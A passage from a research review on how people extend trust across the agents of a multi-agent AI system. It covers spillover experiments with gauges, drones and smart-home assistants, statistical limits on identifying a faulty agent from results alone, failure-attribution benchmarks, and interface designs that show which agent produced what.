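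Rice and Geels dealt with several of these objections in 2010. They dropped the flying task and used four gauges, with three perfect aids alongside each imperfect one. Their unreliable aid made misses (it stayed silent when something was wrong) instead of false alarms (warnings when nothing was wrong). They also varied how much information and feedback participants received. Information and feedback both improved performance overall, but in nearly all the conditions people still let the bad aid affect how much they depended on the good ones. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, stress that the effect persisted even when participants had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability. This suggests that printing "right 95% of the time" beside each agent's name may not stop one bad agent from affecting how much users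 rely on the others, although this sample was small too.

In 2013, Geels-Blair and colleagues increased the number of gauges to eight, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was either perfect or only 70% reliable. The unreliable aid made false alarms for some participants and misses for others. People still grouped the aids together, even though only one in eight was unreliable. False alarms produced more spillover than misses did. A plausible reason is that a false alarm makes people check a gauge unnecessarily, whereas they may never notice a miss. The search agent's failure to mention the figure of 40,000 resembles a miss, because nothing on the manager's screen draws attention to it. The sample was larger than in the earlier experiment, but it again came from a single university.

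Spillover causes practical problems. Lopez and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust made people perform worse with every subsystem, whatever its reliability. In their review of the field, they also list slower responses and more checking of subsystems that were working well.

Stephen Rice is an author of all these gauge experiments and of the two scenario papers discussed next, so the consistent results are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from unconnected laboratories.

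### Imagined failures

Winter and colleagues asked whether spillover occurs without any experience with the aids. Ninety-eight people in European countries imagined a four-hour flight. In one version of the story, the oxygen masks drop, and the pilot explains that the masks' automation failed and there is no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen, from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings than those who read the story without it. For most of the other devices, trust fell nearly as much as for the masks.

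Rice and colleagues repeated the study with 94 Americans, then gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on although the tank is almost full. Trust fell in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes, although the story gave no information about them. Both American samples lost trust in all the devices, but the size of the drop clearly differed from device to device. In the European sample, the evidence for such a difference was only marginal.

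Rice and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that predict this loss of trust. They tested a dozen or so, including age, gender, income, fear of flying and familiarity with automation. The only predictor was how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the other devices on the plane and 18% in the car. Only about 50 people in one study and 60 in the other read about a failure, too few to rule out modest effects of the other characteristics. Rice and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that system-wide trust is widespread regardless of those characteristics. The finding about negative feelings is more credible because it appeared in both studies.

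These participants had nothing to operate and nothing to lose. The studies measure what people say about trust after reading a paragraph, and a passenger who knows one fact about a plane has little choice but to generalize from it. (Whether she is wrong to do so is a question for the next section.)

### Drones and swarms

In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and participants saw performance information, they rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. They were also more likely to check the software's classifications and spent longer doing so, but their own accuracy was lower.

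Some of that extra checking was sensible because one drone really was unreliable, so the lower ratings for the reliable drones are a clearer sign of spillover. Lopez and colleagues also report that the feedback kept participants from trusting all four drones equally. Participants noticed which drone was worse but still held its errors against the others, so $w$ in the formula lay somewhere between 0 and 1.

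Robot swarms are a harder case because no user could keep track of every member. In a swarm, each robot coordinates its movements with its nearest neighbours. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) asked the same online participants to judge swarms that had lost members to different degrees. The more members a swarm had lost, the less participants intended to rely on it, even after the researchers controlled for how well it found its targets. Participants also thought the depleted swarms held together less well and were worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring terrain.

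This is a looser test of system-wide trust than the others. Participants judged the swarm as a whole, so the results don't show whether they would have trusted a surviving robot less. They do suggest that visible damage to some parts can lower trust in the whole by more than the drop in performance justifies. For example, if a progress display shows 3 of 16 sub-agents ending in an error, a user might reject a good answer even though the orchestrator got everything it needed from the other 13. Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both performance and the state of the system, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or rely on one that doesn't.

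### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to make people see the parts of a system as separate by giving each part its own name and voice. Both are examples of what they call "humanness design", features meant to help a machine connect and communicate with its user.

The 82 participants, students with an average age of 19, used a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in a bedroom, a living room, a kitchen and a dining room. On each trial, they could adjust each room themselves with a slider or delegate it to a voice assistant. Half had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, one for each room, each with a different female voice. After each trial, the assistant reported on any task the participant had delegated, for example saying that it had not correctly adjusted the lights in the living room.

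For the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, the living-room automation was only 60% reliable and the rest stayed perfect. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each of the two blocks. The researchers also recorded how often participants delegated each room. The table gives the averages, with the three sound rooms combined:

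| Measure | One voice, first block | One voice, second block | Four voices, first block | Four voices, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the sound rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living room delegated | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Sound rooms delegated | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, as component-specific trust predicts. With one voice, trust in the living room also fell, but trust in the other rooms rose by 19 points. Lopez and colleagues had expected the living room's failures to lower trust in the other rooms. They still classify the rise as system-wide trust because one component's performance changed the ratings of the others. In the gauge experiments, trust fell instead. No positive value of $w$ in the formula can produce a rise, since the average reliability of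 the four rooms dropped from 100% to 90%.

Their conclusion that separate voices promote component-specific trust follows if component-specific trust means the absence of spillover. But it doesn't show that separate voices helped people trust the right component. At the end, participants who heard one voice trusted the rooms that had never failed 44 points more than the living room, while those who heard four voices trusted them only 18 points more. The one-voice group's rating of 65 for those rooms was also more accurate than the four-voice group's 42. On these numbers, the one-voice group distinguished good automation from bad more sharply, even though it showed more spillover.

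Lopez and colleagues consider whether the participants with one voice were simply learning how reliable the sound rooms were. They think system-wide trust is likelier, because the ratings changed while the rooms' reliability did not. But people can still be learning how reliable something is when its reliability is constant, and participants began with little information. They delegated each room on about a third of the first 12 trials, so they had heard roughly four reports on it when they first rated it. More experience can't be the whole explanation, because the participants with four voices completed just as many trials without gaining trust in the sound rooms. The experiment had no group whose automation stayed perfect throughout, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

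Overall, participants delegated the living room less and the sound rooms more in the second block, and the number of voices had no statistically significant effect on this pattern (*p* = 0.295). Lopez and colleagues conclude that the voices changed people's feelings but not their behavior. Yet average delegation of the sound rooms rose from 34% to 51% with one voice and hardly changed with four, which matches the ratings of trust. The experiment does not show that the number of voices affected delegation, but with 41 people in each group and large differences between individuals, it could easily have missed a real effect.

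The experiment also had low stakes. Participants worked at their own pace, faced no penalty for errors, and could set any light themselves with a slider in a few seconds. A manager cannot redo a market report that easily.

### Opposite reactions to the same failure

The rise in trust seen in the smart home is an example of contrast, in which a sound aid looks better beside a bad one. The gauge experiments found assimilation, in which the sound aid's rating moves towards that of the bad one. In the formula, $w$ is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Lopez and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Ross that also found contrast when a reliable subsystem was paired with an unreliable one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a related effect with a single piece of automation. Contrast affected how people adjusted their trust from moment to moment, and failures changed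 their trust more than successes did.

Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang studied whether people differ in how they evaluate one agent in the presence of another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarizes their study, which appeared in *Human Factors* the same year. Some participants showed assimilation, some contrast and some no bias, and assimilation was more common than contrast. Chung and Yang also examined what these patterns meant for communication and team performance in the experiment's "mixed" condition. The summary gives neither the share of participants in each group nor the performance results, so it can't support a claim that one pattern makes teams work better.

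If people do differ in this way, an average can badly misrepresent them. In an invented example, 100 people would each rate a good agent at 70 if they saw it alone. When they see it beside a bad agent, 50 of them lower their rating to 60, 20 raise it to 80, and 30 do not change it. The average is now 67, so an experimenter would report a small loss of trust, although 70 people changed their rating by 10 points. If equal numbers had raised and lowered their ratings, the average would have stayed at 70 and looked like perfect component-specific trust. Opposite changes could also have cancelled out among the participants with four voices in the smart home, whose average trust in the sound rooms barely changed.

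An interface that stresses how much better the analysis agent is than the search agent might help a user who tends to lump them together, but it might lead a user who tends to contrast them to trust the analysis agent too much. Chung and Yang conclude that measures against trust bias should be personalized, which would require finding out which bias each user has.

Chung et al. studied performance in a separate paper, though they didn't sort people by bias. Thirty teams, each with two humans and two software agents, moved coloured blocks to a drop zone. The humans searched for the blocks and gave commands, and the agents carried them out according to fixed rules. Both agents were 100% reliable in one condition, both were 50% reliable in another, and the mixed condition had one of each. Teams finished faster when they trusted the team more, when their trust ratings agreed more, and when the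 two humans communicated in similar ways. These are correlations, so fast, smooth trials may have made people trust their team and agree with each other. The results also raise the question of what happens when two colleagues read the same report and blame different agents for its mistakes, which experiments with one participant at a time can't address.

### What makes several parts look like one system?

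Users may perceive a different number of parts in a system than engineers built. Lopez and colleagues point out that a driver may see a car's adaptive cruise control as one thing, however many algorithms it combines. Users infer the parts from the interface and from what happens when they use it. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) observes that few studies, if any, had considered how people decide where a system ends. It therefore measured how much people trusted a set of human crew members and automated components, and how similar and functionally related they found them.

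Similar looks may encourage people to trust the system as a whole, but making agents look different has not been enough to prevent this. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues with four drones. For half the participants the drones looked alike, and for the rest they differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and behaviour suggested system-wide trust in both groups. People probably saw the differences but still regarded each aircraft as another drone. The smart-home experiment instead changed names, voices and the number of assistants on the menu all at once, so it can't show which of these mattered.

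*Robots engage face-processing less strongly than humans* suggests that spillover occurs because people are unfamiliar with robots, or have little motivation to tell them apart, and so assume that they all have the same characteristics and abilities. If so, trust can spill over too, and someone whose first experience with a group of robots is good may trust the others too much. The manager may have read a dozen well-written reports and come to trust the whole system, including a search agent whose work she has never seen. The experiments above provide little evidence about this danger because nearly all of them studied spillover from failures.

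People seem to judge devices together even when the devices have unrelated functions. People imagining themselves as passengers gave lower ratings to both a seat's video screen and the landing gear, which do different jobs but share an aircraft, an airline and a maintenance crew. Users might likewise treat agents from one company in one app as a single system, however different the agents' jobs are, but no experiment described here tested that.

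The circumstances of use could matter as much as the design. In many of the studies that found system-wide trust, participants worked under time pressure, had a difficult main task or had to do two things at once. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people in such conditions may see full reliance on the automation as their only option, which leaves them unable to treat its parts differently. Length of experience may also matter. Participants returned over several days in Lee and Moray's work and in a 2000 study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which are among the few studies to find component-specific trust. Most of the other studies gave participants about an hour or less with the system. No study in this literature had varied the amount of experience to test whether it explains the difference.

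### From gauges to language-model agents

In every gauge and drone experiment, participants knew which aid had produced which output. Component-specific trust is impossible without that knowledge. A user who finds an error in an orchestrator's single text can't lower her trust in the search agent alone, because she doesn't know that the search agent made the error. Her trust will be system-wide whatever her psychology. In the single-voice smart home, one speaker spoke for several components, but it always named the room in which it had failed. An orchestrator would be comparable if it reported that "the search agent found two conflicting figures", but not if it only presented the finished report.

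The manager also gets less feedback than the study participants did. The smart-home assistants announced their own failures at the end of each trial, and Walliser and colleagues showed their participants performance information. The manager may learn about the wrong sales figure months later or never, because the report contains no sign of the error. A failure can spill over only if the user notices it. For many users of language-model agents, the likelier problem may be positive spillover, where good prose raises trust in facts that nobody has checked.

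Experimenters could also make the aids independent, so that one gauge's aid had no influence on the next and its errors carried no information about the others. Language-model agents may all run on the same underlying model, in which case one agent's failure can be evidence about the rest. They also build on each other's work, so researchers need to distinguish trust from reliance. If any one agent's failure spoils the report, the manager should reject the writing agent's text when the search agent got the facts wrong, even if she still trusts the writing agent completely. Lopez and colleagues make a similar point about industrial plants. Where safe operation requires every subsystem to work, an operator should perhaps stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable. An experiment on language-model agents that counted every rejection of a sound agent's output as a sign of system-wide trust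 would therefore confuse reliance with trust.

The finding that information alone doesn't make people judge each agent separately may carry over best to language-model agents. It held with four gauges and with four drones, even though participants had simple outputs, a clear record of which aid did what, and aids that really were independent. Users of language-model agents have a harder task, which is a reason to expect them to pool their judgments at least as much. These experiments didn't test that, since none had language-model agents divide up a task.

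Researchers studying language models have also examined what happens when several agents agree. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people interact with agents in three configurations with different levels of agreement. Agreement among the agents influenced people's opinions and confidence independently of what the agents said, while a dissenting minority slowed opinion change and led people to deliberate more. How people responded over time depended partly on whether they thought of the agents as independent.

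That complicates the case for making agents look separate, because a user who sees three agents endorse the 65,000 figure may treat their answers as independent even if all three read the same press release.

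## Can a user work out which agent is reliable from results alone?

Suppose the manager orders many reports and eventually finds out which ones were wrong, but never sees what any agent did. It helps to work out how much anyone could learn from this feedback before asking how well people learn from it.

In the earlier example, the search agent is right 95% of the time, the analysis agent 90% and the writing agent 98%. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the report wrong, 83.8% of reports are right and 16.2% are wrong.

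### Who caused a wrong report?

Every error by the analysis agent spoils the report, so the chance that it errs and the report is wrong is simply 10%. Dividing by the chance of a wrong report gives

$$P(\text{analysis agent erred} \mid \text{report wrong}) = \frac{0.10}{0.1621} \approx 62\%$$

The same calculation gives 31% for the search agent and 12% for the writing agent. The percentages for all the agents add up to more than 100% because more than one agent can err on the same report, although in about 95% of wrong reports only one agent erred.

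Someone who knew the three reliabilities could blame the analysis agent every time and be right about 62% of the wrong reports. (She would be wrong about the cargo bikes, where the search agent dropped the rival figure.) But the manager doesn't know the reliabilities, and the results can't supply them. Call them $r_S$, $r_A$ and $r_W$. If $k$ of her $n$ reports turn out right, the probability of that particular record is

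$$(r_S\, r_A\, r_W)^k\,(1 - r_S\, r_A\, r_W)^{n-k}$$

The reliabilities enter this expression only as a product. If the search agent were 90% reliable and the analysis agent 95%, the product would still be 83.8% and the manager would see the same mix of right and wrong reports, but the search agent would now be the most likely source of an error. Three agents that were each 94.3% reliable would also produce the same results. With a thousand reports, she could estimate the product to within about 2 points but still couldn't rank the agents. She could conclude only that each agent is at least as reliable as the whole system, since a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor.

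This holds if she learns only whether each report was right, but she can learn more from the content of a mistake. If a report gives sales of 50,000 and 65,000 but lists growth as 20%, the arithmetic is wrong, which points to the analysis agent. If a sales figure is wrong but the arithmetic is sound, that points to the search agent, although another agent could have garbled the number before it reached the report. She can make either inference only if she knows that separate agents do the searching and the analysis.

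### Leaving an agent out

She could also vary which agents take part. Suppose she does the analysis herself for some reports, without error. Those reports are right whenever the search agent and the writing agent succeed, which is 93.1% of the time. The ratio of the two success rates recovers the missing reliability:

$$\frac{r_S\, r_A\, r_W}{r_S\, r_W} = \frac{0.838}{0.931} = 0.90$$

The method also assumes that the other two agents work equally well whether or not the analysis agent takes part, that the manager can judge every report correctly, and that the two sets of requests are equally hard. To keep the sets similar in difficulty, she could toss a coin to decide which requests to analyze herself. If she took only the easy ones, the ratio would understate the analysis agent's reliability, because the agent would be left with the harder requests.

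It also takes a lot of reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 93.1% and 83.8%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, she needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.931 \times 0.069 + 0.838 \times 0.162\right]}{(0.931 - 0.838)^2} \approx 180$$

reports of each kind. At one report a week, 360 reports take almost seven years, and the developer will have replaced the underlying model long before then. Even with all 360, the 95% confidence interval for the analysis agent's reliability would run from about 83% to 97%. She could conclude that the analysis agent makes errors, but not that it makes more of them than the search agent. Detecting the search agent's smaller shortfall in the same way would take about 970 reports of each kind.

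A developer can run the same task hundreds of times overnight. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents FAMAS, a system that repeats a task on which a multi-agent system failed, uses a language model to turn the logs into comparable sequences of actions, and ranks agents and actions by how suspicious they look statistically. The approach comes from software debugging, where programmers compare what happens in failed and successful runs. In the cargo bike system, all three agents take part in every run, so an agent's presence doesn't help identify which one is at fault. The useful differences between runs are in the agents' actions, such as which sales figure the search agent passes on, and the manager can't see those.

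### When is spillover reasonable?

If the manager can't tell which agent failed, she has good reason to lower her trust in all of them. Suppose her belief about each agent is equivalent to having seen it do nine out of ten jobs correctly, so she expects each to be right 90% of the time. If she instead learns that only the search agent failed on the eleventh job, her estimate falls to 9/11, or 82%, for that agent and rises to 10/11, or 91%, for the other two.

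Now suppose she learns only that the report was wrong. Each agent has a 37% chance of having failed, because 0.10 divided by the 27.1% chance of a wrong report is 0.37. Her estimate for every agent should therefore be

$$0.37 \times 82\% + 0.63 \times 91\% \approx 87.6\%$$

All three lose 2.4 points. This is the correct response to what the user knows, though to an observer who can see the logs it looks like spillover onto two agents that were not at fault. Whether spillover is an error depends on the information the person has.

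Spillover can be reasonable even when the manager knows which agent failed, because the agents may share a weakness. Suppose all three agents run on the same model, and she thinks it is equally likely to be a strong model, which makes each agent 98% reliable, or a weak one, which makes each 80% reliable. She therefore expects the analysis agent to be 89% reliable. When she learns that the search agent failed, the chance that the model is weak rises from 50% to 91%, and her estimate for the analysis agent should drop to 82%, even though she knows it had nothing to do with the failure.

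The airline passengers in the imagined-failure studies were in a comparable position. The pilot told them which device had failed, but the same crew maintains the autopilot and the oxygen masks, and a lapse in one could signal lapses elsewhere. Some loss of trust in the autopilot was therefore reasonable. The reasonable amount depends on how often such faults have a common cause, and the story didn't include that information.

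One objection is that this defence does not cover the gauge and drone experiments. Participants there knew which aid had failed, and some had accurate figures for each aid's reliability, so they had no need to spread the blame. They might have suspected a common cause at first, but a long run of correct answers from the other aids should have removed that suspicion.

A statistical defence remains for people who had to learn each aid's reliability by watching it. A short record is a noisy guide, and if the aids seem to be of the same kind, an estimate that leans towards the group's average is more accurate than one based on each aid's own record alone. If the prior belief is worth $K$ observations and the person has watched an aid $n$ times, the weight on the average should be

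$$w = \frac{K}{K+n}$$

This is the same $w$ as in the formula for system-wide trust. With $K = 10$, a sensible person gives the average a weight of 0.5 after 10 observations and 0.1 after 90, so some spillover is reasonable early on and should fade with experience. Consistent with this, two of the few studies with component-specific trust ran over several days, although they differed from the rest in other ways too.

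This defence of spillover fails for participants who received accurate reliability figures, unless they doubted the figures. They were wrong to let their judgment of one agent affect their trust in the others, which supports the conclusion that people pool their judgments of different agents more than the evidence warrants. Users of a multi-agent product may not be making the same mistake when they lose trust in the whole system after one bad report. To show that they are, an experimenter would have to compare their loss of trust with what the available information justified.

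### Learning from feedback and from other people

Feedback on each agent separately is far more informative than feedback on the final result. If the manager learned after each report whether the analysis agent had done its part, 180 reports would let her estimate its reliability to within about 4 points. The leave-one-out comparison needs twice as many reports and gives a less precise estimate.

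People do learn from such feedback, but their judgments are somewhat distorted. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, used a simulated search-and-rescue task in which ground robots searched an office building and participants worked with two aids at a time. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to how reliable each aid was. But when the two aids differed in reliability, each affected how people judged and used the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar ones.

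Ross also found that, after an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept the next recommendation from a human teammate than from a robot that had made the same error. So people can react differently to the same error depending on who or what they think made it. A sub-agent with a human name and a job title might lose more trust after a mistake than one labelled "search tool", but the experiment did not include language-model agents.

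Unlike the manager, these participants could compare each aid's recommendation with the truth. Research on choosing among several advisers therefore applies best to systems where agents answer the same question separately, and least to those where an orchestrator merges their work.

Users also hear about agents from one another. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that reputation matters especially when people lack direct experience of the person or agent they must trust. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for military settings, the National Academies also expect reputation and gossip to become more important as AI systems gain autonomy. But the model of trust presented in the review covers only one person and one automated agent, not larger groups or the spread of distrust through a network.

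Guo, Yang and Shi's trust inference and propagation model (2023) covers some of that gap. It describes how several people come to trust several robots, and represents one person's trust in one robot by two running totals, one for good experiences and one for bad:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

$\alpha$ rises when the robot does well in front of that person, and $\beta$ rises when it does badly. If a teammate reports more trust in the robot than the person has, $\alpha$ also rises, in proportion to the gap and to how much the person trusts the teammate. If the teammate reports less, $\beta$ rises in the same way. The model also has factors for how strongly each person reacts to each kind of experience.

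In an invented example, the manager has $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$ for the search agent, so her trust is 90%. A colleague she trusts at 80% says he trusts the search agent at 60%. If her reaction factor is 5, $\beta$ rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and her trust falls to 9/11.2, or about 80%, even though she has seen no new failures herself.

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people, and each pair did a search task with two drones. The model matched participants' trust ratings better than a baseline model did. This is good evidence that people use second-hand experience, but it doesn't show that they use it well. If the colleague distrusts the search agent only because the manager told him about her bad report, and she then lowers her own trust because of his distrust, she counts one failure twice.

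The model also assumes that people know which robot did what. Colleagues who see only finished reports can learn the system's overall reliability sooner by combining their records, but they still learn only the product of the agents' reliabilities. They learn more if one of them uses the system without the analysis agent, because their pooled results then include the comparison that would have taken the manager seven years.

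### Software that looks for the agent at fault

Developers have logs of what the agents did, and researchers have tried to automate reading them. The task, called failure attribution, is to name the agent and the step that caused a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one of the systems came from an algorithm that assembles a team of agents for each task. The other, Magentic-One, is hand-built and has much longer logs.

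An error counts as decisive in this benchmark if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Decisive errors are hard to find, even for experts. Three specialists spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in several ways. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, at 53.5% accuracy, while going through the log one step at a time worked best for naming the step, at 14.2%. GPT-4o did much better than chance at naming the agent, since random guessing was right 29% of the time for the automatically assembled systems and 12% for the hand-built one. When shown the whole log, it did worse than chance at naming the step for the automatically assembled systems.

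Later methods mostly change how they present the log. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a graph of which outputs later agents reused, then follow the error backwards through the graph while checking the log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects the earlier steps connected to it by handoffs or by repeated numbers and phrases. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated classifier instead of prompting a general model.

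| Method | Failures used for testing | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three prompts | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, with the task's correct answer supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
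| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, runs averaging 156 steps | about 52% | 22–24% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Failures from the same collection as the training data | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the test conditions differ. The highest figures come from a classifier tested on the kind of failure it was trained on. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task. A developer may have that answer during testing, but a user who needs a market report does not. The software has improved since 2025, but on long runs it still names the wrong agent almost half the time. These results come from 2026 models, so old technology doesn't explain the errors.

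The log must also be complete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with a full record of what each agent received and produced. With that record, the usual method in their tests identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. With only the outputs, and no information about how the system was set up, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. They also estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, because its logs contain only outputs. In the cargo bike system, a log of outputs alone would show the search agent sending 65,000 to the analysis agent, but not the page with the figure of 40,000.

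### Is there always one agent to blame?

Attribution also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became unavoidable, given each agent's role. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blame that agent. Suppose the orchestrator was told to check every figure against a second source. Chen and colleagues would then hold it responsible for the 65,000, whereas applying the Who&When rule to the same events would place the blame on the search agent, which made the earliest decisive error.

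Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, question whether many failures have a single decisive step. They replayed runs in which an agent served simulated airline or retail customers, and could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most cases the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the point where it stopped was labeled as the failure step. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their five sets of failures, without reading anything. In TRAIL, another benchmark, 81% of the runs contained more than one error.

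That criticism affects Who&When less, because the best rule of this kind finds only 16% of the decisive steps in the automatically assembled systems and 12% in the hand-built one, well below the results of Bakish and colleagues. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of the problem because of how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make by themselves.

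Readers of an attribution also have to combine it with what they already know about the agents. In the cargo bike system, always blaming the analysis agent would be right for 62% of wrong reports, so software with 70% accuracy adds less than it seems to. Suppose that exactly one agent failed, that the software names the right one 70% of the time whichever it was, and that its mistakes are split equally between the other two. If it names the writing agent, the chance that the writing agent failed is only 37%. The analysis agent is still more likely to have failed, at 43%, because it fails much more often.

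Errors in attribution matter less over many runs. Across the 58 logs from the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs. A developer could use such counts to decide which agent to fix. But this result comes from one system, and more runs would not correct a method's bias toward attributing errors to a particular kind of agent.

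All of these benchmarks also start from runs known to have failed, whereas the manager has no sign that her report is wrong.

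## Does it help to show which agent did what?

The manager could question the sales figure more easily if the report showed which agent had supplied it. Attribution is information about which agent produced which part of a result. It differs from failure attribution, discussed in the previous section, which means finding the agent at fault. A developer can easily list the agents that took part in a run, but linking one sentence of the finished report to one agent is harder because the orchestrator may have rewritten everything.

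### From one voice to a full trace

Designs range from a single voice that shows none of the agents' work to a trace of every step. The table applies five of these designs to the cargo bike report.

| Design | What the manager could learn about the 65,000 | What it asks of her |
|---|---|---|
| One voice for the whole system | Only what the orchestrator chooses to mention | Reading the report |
| A list of the agents used | A search agent took part | A glance |
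| Separate speakers in a chat | The search agent supplied the figure | Reading several messages and fitting them together |
| A visible plan | One step finds the figure and no step checks it | Reviewing the steps, ideally before the agents start |
| A full trace | The search agent saw 40,000 as well and passed on only 65,000 | Finding a few lines among hundreds |

Developers can combine these designs, as Microsoft did in Magentic-UI, which has an editable plan and a live view of the browser. Each design has a weakness. In a chat, the search agent might post "65,000 bikes sold" and leave out the other figure, as it did in the handoff. With a plan, the agents may not follow it. The trace contains the evidence, but someone has to search through it.

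Suppose the manager spends 20 minutes reading the trace of every report and that this reveals half of the errors. If 16.2% of reports are wrong, as in the earlier example, she catches about one error for every 12 reports she checks, which takes four hours. That may be worth the time before she commits to a new factory, but not for a routine briefing.

### Pictures that stand for agents

In *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) looked for a display that takes less attention than a trace. They designed avatars, small pictures that each stand for one agent, and first tested whether people could tell an agent's job from its picture alone.

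The team used ChatGPT to generate ten specialist avatars and a neutral one with no prop, then revised them over two rounds of comments from 12 outside researchers. The figures were grey and faceless so that people would look at what they were holding or pointing at. The idea-generation agent had a thought bubble with a light bulb, the fact-finding agent held a magnifying glass over a book, and the analysis agent pointed at charts.

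In an online experiment, 100 people in the European Union rated how well each avatar matched each of ten areas of expertise. The researchers discarded nine responses that were incomplete, careless or very fast. On a scale from −1 (strongly disagree) to +1 (strongly agree), the light bulb scored 0.92 for ideas and the magnifying glass scored 0.85 for finding facts. An avatar passed if its intended area scored significantly higher than all nine others. Six of the ten passed, including those for ideas, finding facts, learning about a topic, guidance on decisions, and checking work against rules.

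The other four avatars were too ambiguous. The summarizing avatar held several marked-up documents in one hand and a shorter one in the other, but it scored higher for improving a text (0.58) than for summarizing it (0.51). Rapp and colleagues suspect that props such as sheets of paper or a laptop suit too many jobs.

Participants could see the ten areas, which made matching easier than guessing unaided. The experiment also didn't compare the pictures with plain labels such as "search agent", which people can understand without a picture. Even the clearest avatar shows only what an agent is for, so the magnifying glass would look the same beside 40,000 as beside 65,000.

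### Four versions of one system

For their main study, Rapp and colleagues built a working multi-agent system around four of the avatars that people had recognised: ideas, facts, learning and analysis. A fifth, neutral agent dealt with error messages and remarks such as "thank you". The system ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each participant used one of four versions for four open-ended office tasks:

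| Version | What participants saw | Valid responses |
|---|---|---|
| Text, low detail | A box above the answer that named the agents used | 31 |
| Text, high detail | A box that named the agents and gave the purpose of each | 32 |
| Avatar, low detail | One merged figure beside the answer, with the props of all the agents used | 28 |
| Avatars, high detail | A separate output from each agent, with its own figure beside it | 30 |

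Participants rated their trust in the system before and after the tasks. Afterwards they also rated their workload and their satisfaction with the explanations. Of the 124 people recruited, 121 gave valid responses.

The four versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures (all *p* > 0.10). A Bayesian analysis found only modest evidence that the versions had the same effect. Its Bayes factors were below 0.5, so the data were more than twice as probable if the effects were the same as if they differed. With about 30 people per version, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

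Across all versions, trust hardly changed during the session (by 0.11 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4). Participants tended to agree that the explanations were useful for reaching their goals. They were closer to neutral on whether the explanations helped them judge the system's accuracy, which the manager would need to know.

### What people said in interviews

Twenty randomly chosen participants, five from each version, then gave interviews of about 20 minutes. Most of those who had seen little detail felt they were dealing with one agent, although the screen had indicated several. One said of the brief text, "I felt like I was talking to the same person". People noticed the merged avatar but treated it as decoration. The detailed text made some people aware of several agents, but others ignored it, and one couldn't tell at first whether the box was part of the answer.

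Participants liked the separate avatars most. One said that someone who only needed fresh ideas could go straight to the answer with the right avatar. Another, who described choosing between a data-analysis perspective and a general summary, was "totally confused" at first to receive four or five responses instead of one, but soon got used to it.

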